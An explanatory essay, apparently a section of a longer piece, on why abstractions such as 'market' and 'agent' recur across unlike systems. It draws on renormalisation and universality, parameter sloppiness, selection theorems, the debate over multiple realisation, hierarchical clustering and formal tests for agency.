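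### Adding and rescaling

Physicists speak of universality when systems with different parts behave the same way at large scales. The simplest case is the central limit theorem, which explains why the sum of many independent random quantities nearly always follows a normal distribution. *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* derives the theorem by repeatedly adding two independent copies of a random variable and dividing the sum by √2.

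Dividing by √2 keeps the variance the same, but the rest of the distribution's shape changes. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and excess kurtosis compares the weight of its tails with those of a normal distribution. Both are zero for a normal distribution. Each round divides the skewness by √2 and halves the excess kurtosis. The time until the next radioactive decay follows an exponential distribution, which starts out very lopsided:

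| Rounds | Copies added | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

The resting angle of a spun wheel has a very different distribution, which is flat with sharp ends and has an excess kurtosis of −1.2. After ten rounds of coarse-graining and rescaling, its excess kurtosis is about −0.001, and the decays and the wheel are hard to tell apart. The normal distribution is a fixed point, which means that each round leaves it unchanged. Physicists call this repeated process renormalisation.

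Some differences don't shrink. Each round multiplies the mean by √2, so we must set it to zero first. In renormalisation terms, the mean is relevant, while skewness and kurtosis are irrelevant. The variance must also be finite. The average of two independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as either one alone, so adding more of them never produces a normal distribution.

### Magnets and fluids

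In a sealed container below 647 K (374 °C), water and steam can exist side by side at different densities. The difference shrinks as the temperature rises and disappears at the critical point. A magnet loses its magnetisation in much the same way at its own critical temperature. According to *Critical-point universality and fluids* (Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers, 1977), Pierre Curie noticed in 1895 that his curves for nickel closely resembled those for carbon dioxide.

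Close to the critical temperature T_c, the density difference and the magnetisation are both proportional to

((T_c − T)/T_c)^β,

where β is called a critical exponent. Experiments collected in *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* include values for β of 0.324 ± 0.002 for a fluid and 0.325 ± 0.002 for a magnet whose atoms line up along a single axis. Theory predicts about 0.3265. With this exponent, halving the distance to the critical temperature reduces the density difference or the magnetisation by about 20%.

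The agreement isn't perfect. Another measurement in the same collection gives 0.341 ± 0.002 for a fluid. *Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* finds that experiments generally agree very well with theory, but also lists "several remarkable discrepancies". For example, one value of another exponent for manganese fluoride is 2.4 standard deviations above the prediction, and a second value is 3.5 below it.

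Physicists explain the shared exponents with the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets, or spins, that each point up or down and tend to agree with their neighbours. The philosopher Robert Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, describes a method that the physicist Leo Kadanoff developed:

1. Divide the grid into blocks of, say, nine spins.
2. Replace each block with a single spin that points the way most of the nine do.
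3. Shrink the new grid until its spins are as close together as the old ones were.
4. Find the interaction strengths that best describe the new spins, and repeat.

Most details of the original interactions fade with each round, as skewness does. The distance from the critical temperature and the strength of any outside magnetic field grow, as the mean does, so an experimenter has to tune both. Systems that approach the same fixed point form a universality class and have the same exponents. The class depends on the number of dimensions and on the symmetry of the quantity that vanishes at the critical point. For instance, a flat film of Ising spins has a β of 1/8. Nickel's spins can point in any direction, so nickel belongs to a different class from carbon dioxide, and the resemblance Curie noticed is only approximate.

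*Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* lists mixtures of two liquids, a form of brass and protein solutions as members of the Ising class, along with fluids and single-axis magnets. This is strong evidence that very different materials can share an abstraction, but the shared abstraction is narrow. Carbon dioxide reaches its critical point at 304 K, more than 300 degrees below water's, and the shared exponent doesn't help predict either temperature. The exponent describes behaviour only near the critical point, where liquid and vapour form patches of every size, which makes the system a hard case for theories with separate layers.

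### A few combinations of parameters

People can predict many systems that are far from a critical point without knowing most of their details. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) looked for a common reason. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes compressing a system's parameters from compressing its states. In a gas, for example, a summary of states replaces the positions of all the molecules, while a summary of parameters replaces the numbers that describe how the molecules interact.

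Machta and colleagues measured how easily data can distinguish two slightly different settings of a model's parameters. If P(x) is the probability of observing x, and θᵢ and θⱼ are two of the parameters, the measure is the Fisher information matrix,

gᵢⱼ = −Σₓ P(x) ∂² log P(x) / ∂θᵢ∂θⱼ.

Each eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how much the combination affects what people observe. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small eigenvalues are called sloppy.

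The first example is a particle that hops along a line of sites. Seven parameters give the chances that it stays where it is or moves one, two or three sites to the left or right. After a single step, all seven are equally easy to measure. After several steps, the most important combination of parameters is the rate at which particles appear or disappear, followed by their average drift and then by the diffusion constant, which determines how fast they spread out. The remaining four combinations affect only finer features such as skewness and kurtosis, and become steadily harder to measure.

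The central limit theorem applies again here, because the particle's position is a sum of hops. Suppose one particle chooses equally among all seven moves, while another never moves exactly two sites and chooses equally among the other five. A single hop of two sites shows that a particle follows the first rule. But both rules have a variance of 4 per step, so after 100 steps each particle is typically about 20 sites from where it started. Someone who saw only the final positions would need millions of them to tell the rules apart.

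The second example is an Ising model at its critical temperature, with 64 × 64 spins and 13 parameters. When Machta and colleagues used every spin as data, two parameter combinations, the temperature and the external field, had large eigenvalues, while the other eleven had smaller ones of roughly similar size. They then repeatedly reduced the data to fewer spins, spaced further apart. The two large eigenvalues hardly changed, but the others shrank at every step.

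They also compared these results with models of radioactive decay, a neural network and a chain of chemical signals inside a cell. In all of them, each successive parameter combination matters much less than the one before. The eigenvalues cover a much wider range than those of a random matrix would. If one eigenvalue is ten billion times smaller than another, measuring its parameter combination equally well takes ten billion times as much data.

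This explanation applies well beyond critical points, but less is known about why it works outside physics. In the hopping and Ising models, the pattern comes from observing the system on a much larger scale than its parts. Machta and colleagues point out that models in biology often lack such a clear separation of scales. The pattern also disappears if experimenters design their measurements to isolate one parameter at a time. The calculation compares different settings of one model, so it can explain why two markets with different traders behave alike only if a single model already covers both.

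### Selection for the same job

The bacterium in Wentworth's example, *E. coli*, finds sugar despite very noisy measurements. As he explains in the AXRP interview, its sensor molecules carry small chemical groups whose number rises when the sugar concentration rises and returns to normal when the concentration is steady. The number therefore indicates whether the concentration has recently been rising. The bacterium keeps swimming if it has, and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a random direction.

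A person climbing a hill in thick fog could follow the same rule as a bacterium searching for food, by walking on while the ground rises and otherwise turning at random. The person and the bacterium are made of different parts, but both need a measurement, a memory of earlier measurements and a way to change direction. Natural selection favours bacteria with this arrangement because they find more food. A programmer who trained a robot for a similar task might well end up with the same arrangement in silicon.

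Wentworth uses the name "selection theorems" for results that would derive a system's structure from the pressure that shaped it. One family, the coherence theorems, concerns traders whom nobody can exploit. Under certain conditions, such a trader behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the trader prefers them. Competition tends to remove easily exploited traders, so the survivors should share this structure whatever they trade.

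Another candidate is modularity, the division of a system into parts that interact mostly within themselves. Organisms are very modular, and researchers have found something similar in trained neural networks. But Wentworth thinks the usual measures of modularity count connections in a network when they should probably measure how information flows between the parts. He expects that, without a better definition, any theorem about modularity will prove little despite strong assumptions. Selection is therefore a plausible explanation supported by many examples, but it has much less mathematics behind it than universality.

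Selection also explains only the features that help a system do its job. Rosenberg, in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, agrees that natural selection produces the same function in different materials, but argues that differences between the materials hinder exact general laws. A drug that blocks the bacterium's sensor would have no effect on the robot.

### Simple things turn up often

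Ruthenis's point that short concepts are more likely to recur by chance is even stronger when a random process produces a rule that generates the pattern, rather than the pattern itself. A coin flipped 1,000 times has a one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of alternating perfectly between heads and tails, starting with heads. If the flips instead encode a computer program, and a 100-bit program prints that sequence, the chance of getting the sequence is at least one in 2¹⁰⁰.

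Natural processes often repeat simple rules, as when a crystal adds one layer after another or a plant keeps branching, so we should expect spirals, lattices and branching trees in systems with no shared ancestor or purpose. This may also be part of why vectors are useful in so many places. But the argument depends on which rules arise easily in nature, and without a theory of those rules we cannot use it to estimate how likely a concept such as "market" is to appear. It also cannot explain why unrelated animals have complicated organs that do the same job, which selection explains much better.

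### Is a shared kind only a list?

Philosophers have debated whether concepts such as "money" describe anything their instances have in common. In *Special Sciences* (1974), Jerry Fodor argued that economics and psychology do not reduce to physics, even if every event they describe is a physical event. His example was Gresham's law, often stated as "bad money drives out good." If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other.

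Reducing the law to physics in Fodor's sense would require a further law linking "monetary exchange" to a single kind of physical event. But some people pay with strings of shells, others with dollar bills and others by signing a cheque. A physical description of all these events would be a long list joined by "or", and Fodor thought it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if that list matched a natural kind in physics. Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for cases like this, where one higher-level kind has many physical forms.

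Jaegwon Kim accepted multiple realisation but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), he compared multiply realised kinds to jade, a name that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose we check millions of pieces of jade, find them all green, and then discover that every one was jadeite. We would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. Kim concluded that "jade is green" is really two laws, and that jade is not a scientific kind.

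He argued that the same is true of pain if it has different physical bases in humans, reptiles and Martians. The effects of each instance of pain come from its physical base, so evidence that pain causes anxiety in humans gives no reason to expect the same of Martians. There could be separate sciences of human and Martian pain, but no single science of pain. By the same reasoning, studying fish markets would give us no evidence about markets among microbes.

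One objection is that any kind can be split in this way, since every emerald is either African or not. Kim replied that African and other emeralds are similar enough to support a single law, while jadeite and nephrite are not. His reply seems right, but it depends on which similarities count. Xenon and a magnet are less alike than the two types of jade, yet someone who has measured β in xenon can predict it for a single-axis magnet. A list of unlike things can therefore support predictions from one item to another if there is a reason their differences don't affect the property being predicted.

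For pain, natural selection may provide such a reason. If Martians evolved among dangers that could injure them, we could reasonably expect their pain to make them avoid injury, because that is probably what it evolved to do. But we would have no reason to expect aspirin to relieve it. Kim's argument is much stronger against the prediction about aspirin than against the one about avoiding injury.

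Kim also allowed that all pains share a pattern of causes, effects and links to other mental states. He thought this might be enough for a shared concept of pain without a corresponding property in the world. The natural-abstraction hypothesis needs a little more than a shared concept, because the pattern must also help with predictions. In *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, Ned Block concluded that much, but not all, of the case against reduction survives Kim's criticism. Todorović and Bregant (2025), in *Sacrificing Natural Kinds*, object to Fodor on different grounds. They argue that cognitive science succeeds by combining knowledge from several levels, which would be hard if each science were as independent as he claimed.

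Fodor's argument also leaves open why higher-level laws work. Loewer (2019), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, quotes him admitting in 1997 that this baffled him. Fodor implied that he did not expect to find an answer soon.

### What does renormalisation explain?

Philosophers also disagree about why renormalisation succeeds as an explanation. Reutlinger argues in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?* (2016) that it works in an ordinary way, by identifying what different systems have in common. Fluids and single-axis magnets, for example, have the same exponents because they have the same number of dimensions and the same type of symmetry. Marc Lange has defended a similar view.

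Batterman replies that listing the features fluids and magnets share leaves out the hardest part, which is showing why dimension and symmetry matter while the forces between the atoms do not. Renormalisation does this by showing that changing those forces, even enough to turn one material into another, leaves the exponents the same.

Alexander Franklin's *Universality Reduced* (2019) combines the two views. He thinks an explanation must show both that the systems share certain features and that their remaining differences are irrelevant. But he rejects Batterman's claim that such an explanation cannot be reduced to facts about molecules.

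Their disagreement is partly about infinity. An exact fixed point requires correlations over infinite distances, which no real fluid has. Franklin treats the infinity as an approximation and uses lower-level physics to explain why it is a good one. At the critical point, turning liquid into vapour takes no extra energy and the fluid is extremely easy to compress, so bubbles can grow to any size. They scatter light, which turns a clear fluid milky white. Because the bubbles vary so much in size, the fluid looks much the same over a wide range of scales, which is all the method needs. Saatsi and Reutlinger also reject the argument from infinite limits in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*.

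Franklin acknowledges that his account of the molecules is a rough physical argument, but his two conditions are a good standard for any explanation of a shared abstraction. Economists can easily list what markets have in common, but it is much harder to show that nothing else about them matters, and there is no method as general as renormalisation for doing so.

### "Market" and "agent"

Renormalisation explains shared behaviour at critical points and in sums of many independent parts. Such sums also occur outside physics, so the central limit theorem can explain why measurements in biology and economics often follow a normal distribution. But a market is not a sum of independent parts, because its traders respond to one another, and an agent's parts are not interchangeable. Of the four explanations, universality in the physicist's sense is the least likely to cover the concept of a market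 or an agent.

Selection is the best candidate explanation for why "agent" fits such unlike systems. It applies to organisms, companies and trained machines, and it accounts for the features that lead people to call them agents, such as tracking their surroundings and acting on what they detect. "Market" probably needs two explanations. The basic arrangement should arise often because it is simple, requiring only parties that have different things and can each gain by exchanging them. Selection can then explain why some markets last and come to work in similar ways. Compression of parameters may help explain why a few quantities, such as supply and demand, are enough to predict prices roughly.

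Financial markets also show that selection may produce a looser kind of agent than theorists expect. Markets are very hard to exploit, so the coherence theorems seem to imply that a market as a whole should have a utility function. Wentworth found that economists had already proved otherwise, even for ideal markets. Suppose a group of traders begins with 100 shares in each of two companies and ends with 150 in each. The price at which they will then swap one company's shares for the other's depends on which traders grew richer along the way. If those who prefer the first company did, its shares will be worth more.

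The coherence theorems assume that preferences do not depend on history in this way. Wentworth therefore kept the idea that markets resemble agents and concluded that the theorems' definition of an ideal agent needed to change. If he is right, bacteria and markets share something weaker than a utility function, which nobody has yet defined precisely.

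## Is there a continuum between a particular object and "agent"?

Alice is a human, a human is an animal, an animal is an evolved organism and, on some definitions, an evolved organism is an agent. Each successive category covers more things and supports fewer predictions about any one of them. If we know that Alice is a human, we can expect her to have two lungs and probably to talk. If we know only that she is an animal, we can still expect her to eat, but if we know only that she is an agent, we can expect little more than that she pursues some goal.

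The step from "Alice" to "human" goes from one object to a class of objects, unless a species is itself an individual, as Ghiselin argued. Each later step goes from one class to a wider one. Ruthenis asked whether this widening is gradual or has a break between concepts about our own world and concepts such as "agent". He found a continuum hard to make sense of.

### Is there anything between "human" and "agent"?

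Ruthenis sees a big jump between the concept of a particular object and the concept of "agent". A concept halfway between them might cover humans, companies and governments but not agents in general. He argues that people have no word for such a concept, so it can't be useful enough for many minds to converge on it.

Lawyers have a concept close to this, the "legal person", which can own property, make contracts and go to court. The term covers humans, companies and many public bodies, but not bacteria. It is useful because a supplier with an unpaid bill can take much the same steps against any of them. But it doesn't fill the gap quite as Ruthenis had in mind. Any society that enforces agreements, on any planet, could use the concept, so it seems to be another recurring abstraction that is merely narrower than "agent".

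A commenter proposed "animal" or "organic life" as the missing concept and recommended biological classification as a case study, since biologists sort organisms by ancestry, form, function and ecology. Ruthenis replied that "animal" is as firmly tied to the real world as "Earthly tree". He wanted a useful concept that doesn't clearly belong to either side, and intermediate generality alone was not enough. Concepts of intermediate generality are easy to find, such as "ape", "primate", "mammal" and "vertebrate" between "human" and "animal".

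But "animal", like "tree", has two definitions, only one of which ties it to the Earth. That one defines animals by ancestry, as the descendants of one population that lived more than half a billion years ago. The other defines them by function, roughly as multicellular organisms that feed on other organisms. Speakers seldom have to choose between the definitions, because nearly everything they have met fits both or neither.

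Wings are a harder case for Ruthenis, whose preferred criterion is whether a concept recurs without copying. Birds, bats and pterosaurs (extinct flying reptiles) evolved flight separately, but their wings all developed from a forelimb inherited from the same ancestor, so the limb bones were copied. "Vertebrate wing" is a useful concept because someone who finds a new fossil wing of this type can expect a single bone in the upper arm, even though flight doesn't require one. It seems to be the kind of concept Ruthenis was looking for, and it exists because independence from copying is a matter of degree.

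### Adding detail to a genetic algorithm

Ruthenis also suggested a way to build a continuum deliberately. It starts with "systems produced by a genetic algorithm", which he regards as a purely theoretical concept. A genetic algorithm is a program that copies candidate solutions to a problem with small random changes, keeps the best ones and repeats. One could add conditions to the algorithm, such as an inherited code with four letters, an ocean or a particular asteroid impact, until it matched the conditions of evolution on Earth exactly.

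He expects that each concept along the way would turn up in many places, in exactly one place or nowhere at all, so his criterion could still classify it. Some simple arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose evolution takes place independently on a million other planets, and each added detail is as likely as not to be true of any of them:

| Details added | Average number of other planets that fit |
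|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 977 |
| 15 | 31 |
| 20 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0.000001 |

The number of matching planets halves with each added detail, so the sequence has no sharp break. But going from dozens of planets to probably none takes only about ten details, and a full description of life on Earth would need vastly more. Most concepts in the sequence would therefore fall clearly on one side of this transition.

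Where the boundary falls also depends on the size of the universe. With 10²⁴ planets, it would come at about 80 details instead of 20. A concept with 50 details would then apply to almost a billion planets, whereas in the smaller universe it would almost certainly apply only to the Earth.

The three-way classification of things as turning up many times, once or never is also very easy to satisfy, because it excludes only things that turn up two or three times. The gap would be more interesting if useful concepts were common near both ends of the sequence and rare in the middle.

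There is some reason to expect this. A concept is useful when a few features allow people to predict many others. Features can go together because of shared history or because they do a job together. Mammals have hair, produce milk and have three small bones in the middle ear. Hair doesn't require ear bones, but mammals inherited both. A bacterium's sensor, memory and motor go together because it needs all three to find sugar. Features picked from the middle of the list usually have neither connection. Knowing that a planet has one large moon and organisms with a four-letter genetic code would help someone predict little else. This is a better argument for a gap than the lack of a word, though history and function can also work together, as they do in wings.

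### When are levels distinct?

A commenter on Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* suggested treating naturalness as a matter of degree. Some abstractions are easier to use than others, and minds will tend to adopt the easier ones. The strong form of the hypothesis would then be that a few abstractions are much easier to use than anything similar to them. Another commenter replied that ease of use isn't enough, because an easy abstraction that doesn't fit the world leads to wrong predictions. Both views leave open how much better the good abstractions are than similar ones.

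A method of grouping data gives a simple picture of what it would mean for levels to stand out. Rose (1998), in *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems*, presents it as a way to avoid many of the poor solutions that other methods get stuck in. For points on a line, it works as follows:

1. Place several centres among the points and choose a high value for a number T, called the temperature.
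2. Let each point x belong partly to every centre y, with a weight proportional to exp(−(x − y)²/T). At high temperatures the weights are almost equal, and at low ones nearly all the weight goes to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the weighted average of the points, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres stop moving.
4. Lower T a little, nudge the centres slightly apart and return to step 2.

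At high temperatures all the centres end up at the average of the data, so there is only one group. To see when it splits, suppose two centres are a small distance c on either side of the average. One round of step 3 changes this distance to about 2Vc/T, where V is the variance of the data, so the centres move apart if T is less than 2V and fall back together if it is greater. The temperature is therefore a rough tolerance for error, because one centre is enough until its average squared error exceeds T/2.

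For data in several dimensions, V is the largest variance in any direction. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026) restates this threshold for the first split. *Multi-Resolution Online Deterministic Annealing* (2022) applies the same kind of rule to each later group, using the variance within that group.

Two sets of four points show how much the results can differ:

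| Points | Temperature at which one group becomes two | Temperature at which two groups become four | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −11, −9, 9, 11 | 202 | 2 | 101 |
| −9, −3, 3, 9 | 90 | 20 | 4.5 |

The first set has a variance of 101, so it splits at a temperature of 202. Each pair has a variance of only 1 and holds together until the temperature falls to about 2. In the second set, each pair has a variance of 9 but splits at 20 rather than at the 18 this variance suggests, because at 20 each inner point still belongs about 3% to the opposite group, which raises each group's variance to 10. Such overlaps generally complicate the later splits, and Rose's thesis, *Deterministic annealing, clustering, and optimization*, calculates only the first split exactly.

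Suppose one person works at a temperature of 144 and another at 9. With the first set of points, both will find the same two groups. With the second set, the person at 144 will find one group and the person at 9 will find four. People with very different tolerances for error can share a level that holds over a wide range of temperatures.

The second set also shows that a short range is not evidence of a real level. Its points are evenly spaced, so they have no natural dividing point, but the two-group description still holds over a 4.5-fold range. Data with clear groups inside larger groups should produce several long ranges. *Cascade of Phase Transitions for Multi-Scale Clustering* (2020) uses this series of splits to find the structure of a dataset, estimating the temperature of the next split from the variance within each subgroup.

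In principle, the same method could show whether humans, companies and governments form a group of their own among agents. But the thresholds depend on how one measures distance, and there is no obvious scale for how far a company is from a bacterium, as there is for points on a line.

### Levels that run together

Condensation works best when the levels are far apart. Eisenstat's hard cases are systems with structure at every size, such as a tree with a bough so large that nobody can infer the tree's overall shape without looking at the bough.

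A random walk is a simpler example. Suppose a walk is generated by 1,000 coin flips, with one step up for each head and one step down for each tail. Carol summarises the walk by its position after 500 flips, then adds the positions after 250 and 750, and continues to halve each stretch. Once her first number is known, the two halves of the walk are independent. Bob does the same but makes his first cut after 490 flips. The two parts of the walk are also independent once his first number is known.

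Carol's and Bob's numbers are close but not equal. If Carol estimates her number from Bob's, her typical error will be about three steps, compared with about 22 if she knew nothing about the walk. If Bob has also recorded the position after 510 flips at a lower level of his hierarchy, her typical error falls to about two steps. A few of Bob's latents together therefore nearly determine one of Carol's, although none matches it. Eisenstat expects similar results for systems without well-separated latents. Two minds could share almost all their information about such a system without having a concept in common.

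The Ising model at its critical temperature has the same problem in two dimensions. Large patches of upward spins contain islands of downward spins, which contain smaller islands of upward spins, and so on. If two physicists merged the spins into blocks, but one shifted the grid by one spin, they would get different block spins. Eisenstat wants to know how the latents in two such schemes are related, and considers the question open.

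The middle of the chain from Alice to "agent" is somewhat like this. Lineages have split at many times, so there are branches within branches at almost every depth between "human" and "animal". Each branch is real, in the sense that its members share an ancestor that outsiders lack. But textbooks choose how many levels to name between "human" and "animal" largely for convenience.

### When does a goal explain behaviour?

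"Agent" is less clearly defined than "human" or "animal". In the AXRP interview, Wentworth described agency as a name for a cluster of ideas that includes intelligence, optimisation and models of the world. He expects that researchers will have to work these ideas out together, much as Newton had to with force, mass and acceleration. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) uses a definition that places no restriction on goals and is weak enough to cover all living organisms, including bacteria. Every step of the chain holds under that definition, but under stricter ones an oak might be an evolved organism without being an agent.

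The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging whether something is an agent by what helps us predict it. People take the intentional stance towards something when they predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They take the physical stance when they rely on what it is made of and on the laws of physics. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path more easily than the idea that the stone wants to reach the ground, which wouldn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because "it keeps the room near 20 °C" and "it turns on the heating whenever the room is too cold" are about equally simple descriptions.

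Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links what it detects to what it does, and an agent by a goal that it pursues more or less well. If D is the probability that devices of all kinds would produce the observed behaviour, G is the same probability for agents, and the two are equally likely at the start, then

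P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and the square in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different fixed rules. An agent's goal could be any of the balloons.

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Probability of the other explanation |
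|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | About 4 in a billion |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 8% |

The indirect route is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct one, because a simple rule would be unlikely to lead to such a hard-to-reach balloon by accident. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. From this path, an observer who allowed for changes of goal would be almost certain that the triangle was an agent, while one who assumed a single goal would be almost certain that it was a device. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition relative. Their probabilities measure an observer's confidence, so a probability of 8% doesn't mean that the triangle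 has 8% of full agency.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that does come in degrees. It is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system pursues a certain goal, with whatever level of skill fits best, than by assuming that it chooses at random. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The mouse scores 1 bit if it always goes to the cheese, about 0.28 bits if it does so 80% of the time, and zero if it moves at random.

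A system also scores zero for any goal its actions cannot affect. But a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score 1 bit too, because the measure counts systematic failure as well as success. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so a system that makes ten decisions between two options could score up to 10 bits. A company might therefore score more than a bacterium just because an observer recorded more of its decisions.

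### Would it adapt?

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping the flow of water, so a test that looks only at what the rock does could mistake it for an agent with that goal. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made this objection to the agents and devices test in *Discovering Agents*, and added that the test has little evidence to use when a system makes only one simple choice. They propose instead that agents are systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions had different effects. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, whereas a company would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

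Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse on ice between two squares. The mouse slips in the wrong direction 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left. If the mouse learns about the change and starts going left, its policy depends on where the cheese is. The experimenter can work out which variables are decisions and which are goals by making many such changes and seeing which policies respond. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right answer under certain assumptions, such as that every agent responds optimally.

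A finished thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers pass the test together. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

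The same reasoning probably applies to *E. coli*. A bacterium would presumably keep swimming towards sugar even if the sugar had become poisonous, while natural selection would in time favour bacteria that avoided it, so the evolving population would pass the test but a single bacterium would fail. Wentworth rates bacteria more generously, expecting a human to be closer to an ideal agent than *E. coli* is, but both to be much closer than a rock.

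*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) offers a weaker requirement that might separate the bacterium from the thermostat. To have agency, a system must transform its input so that the input can't be recovered from the output, and the transformation must be able to change over time. A simple thermostat turns many temperatures into "on" or "off", but always in the same way. The bacterium's response to a given amount of sugar depends on how much it has encountered recently, so it may qualify. The paper proposes this only as a necessary condition, so a system that meets it isn't necessarily an agent.

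### Companies, governments and other groups

*Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation between a researcher and an AI model, gives examples of agents made of other agents, such as a company made of departments and a state made of citizens. "Agent" is therefore a single concept in the kind ordering that can apply at several levels of the part–whole ordering. Any test for agency in companies and governments has to deal with both the whole and its parts.

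The adaptation test can give different answers at different levels of detail. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a learning system with two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed description, there are two agents. The actor tries to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict accurately, so neither has the reward itself as its goal. In a coarser description, there is one agent, and its goal is the reward. The test can also go wrong when agents have exactly the same goal, as the employees of a company might, because it then counts them as one agent.

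In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) explain why both descriptions of the actor and critic are correct. They prove that the model with one agent is a valid causal abstraction of the model with two, so the models still match after corresponding changes to each. They count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint behaviour as the pursuit of a goal successfully predicts what it will do.

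They also prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't be an agent in this sense, except trivially, if none of its parts ever changes its policy in response to anything else in the model. The exception is necessary because anything can be described as an agent with a goal that every outcome satisfies equally.

To test the idea, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. If q is a country's own pollution and Q is the total for all five, the value of the result to one of its citizens is

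aq − bq² − dQ²,

where a, b and d differ from person to person. The researchers changed some citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would then pollute. They compared this with the predictions of a model in which each country was a single agent with a formula of the same type.

The results depended on the voting system. When voters reported how strongly they wanted each outcome and paid for any loss their votes imposed on others, treating the countries as agents reduced the error by 95%, compared with assuming that pollution would stay the same. When each country adopted the median vote, the error fell by 89%. When one randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error rose by 9%, probably because no single set of preferences fits a country that might follow any of its citizens.

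The simulation is only a proof of concept. The countries' goals have the same mathematical form as the citizens', which makes the agent model more likely to fit. The study still suggests that whether a government is an agent depends on how it makes decisions. Jørgensen and colleagues think such tests could be used to detect when several AI systems have begun to act as one agent with a goal that none of them has separately.

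### Is agency in the eye of the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency depends on prior choices by the observer. They start from a common definition with four conditions:

1. The system has a boundary. But someone using a stick could count as one system with or without the stick.
2. The system is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not fall by itself. But drawing this distinction in general requires choosing which causes to include in the model.
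3. The system has a goal. But even a broken thermostat that always gives the same output could have that output as its goal, so an observer has to decide which goals are meaningful.
4. The system adapts. But a fixed rule that gives different responses to different situations could count as adapting or as never changing.

The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal proof for later. They also call the observer's choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, since they suggest choosing a frame of reference by how well it predicts or explains, and that would make the choice much less arbitrary. A train's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but physicists can convert exactly between frames, so observers who measure different speeds can still agree about the train's motion. There is no such conversion rule for agency yet, although Jørgensen and colleagues' abstractions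 provide something similar in special cases by showing how an account with two agents and an account with one can both be true of the same system.

The various accounts differ most over bacteria and over groups. The entries below that include "probably" are inferences from the definitions.

| Account | Does agency come in degrees? | A single bacterium | Companies and governments |
|---|---|---|---|
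| Dennett | Yes, since the intentional stance can help more or less | Probably passes, since biologists find the stance helpful | Probably pass where their supposed aims predict what they do |
| Orseau and colleagues | No, though the observer's confidence does | Probably borderline, since its rule is so short | Probably depends on which goals and rules the observer considers |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | Probably fails without the evolution that shaped it | A company that sets prices passes |
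| MacDermott and colleagues | Yes | Probably has a positive score for finding sugar | Probably have a positive score for some goals |
| Jørgensen and colleagues | Only in how well a single goal predicts the group | Outside the scope of their examples | Simulated countries pass under some voting systems |
| Wentworth | Yes, as closeness to an ideal agent | Further from the ideal than a human, much closer than a rock | Markets resemble agents but lack a utility function |

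### How much of the gap survives?

The jump from "human" to "agent" looks largest when "agent" is defined weakly. If the concept covers thermostats, a human shares very little with a typical example of it. If it covers only systems that would change their policies if circumstances changed, it excludes finished thermostats and rocks. If those systems must also be able to make and keep agreements, the concept is close to "legal person". These stricter definitions are useful concepts themselves and fill much of the gap between "human" and "agent", so Ruthenis's claim that nothing lies between the two seems wrong.

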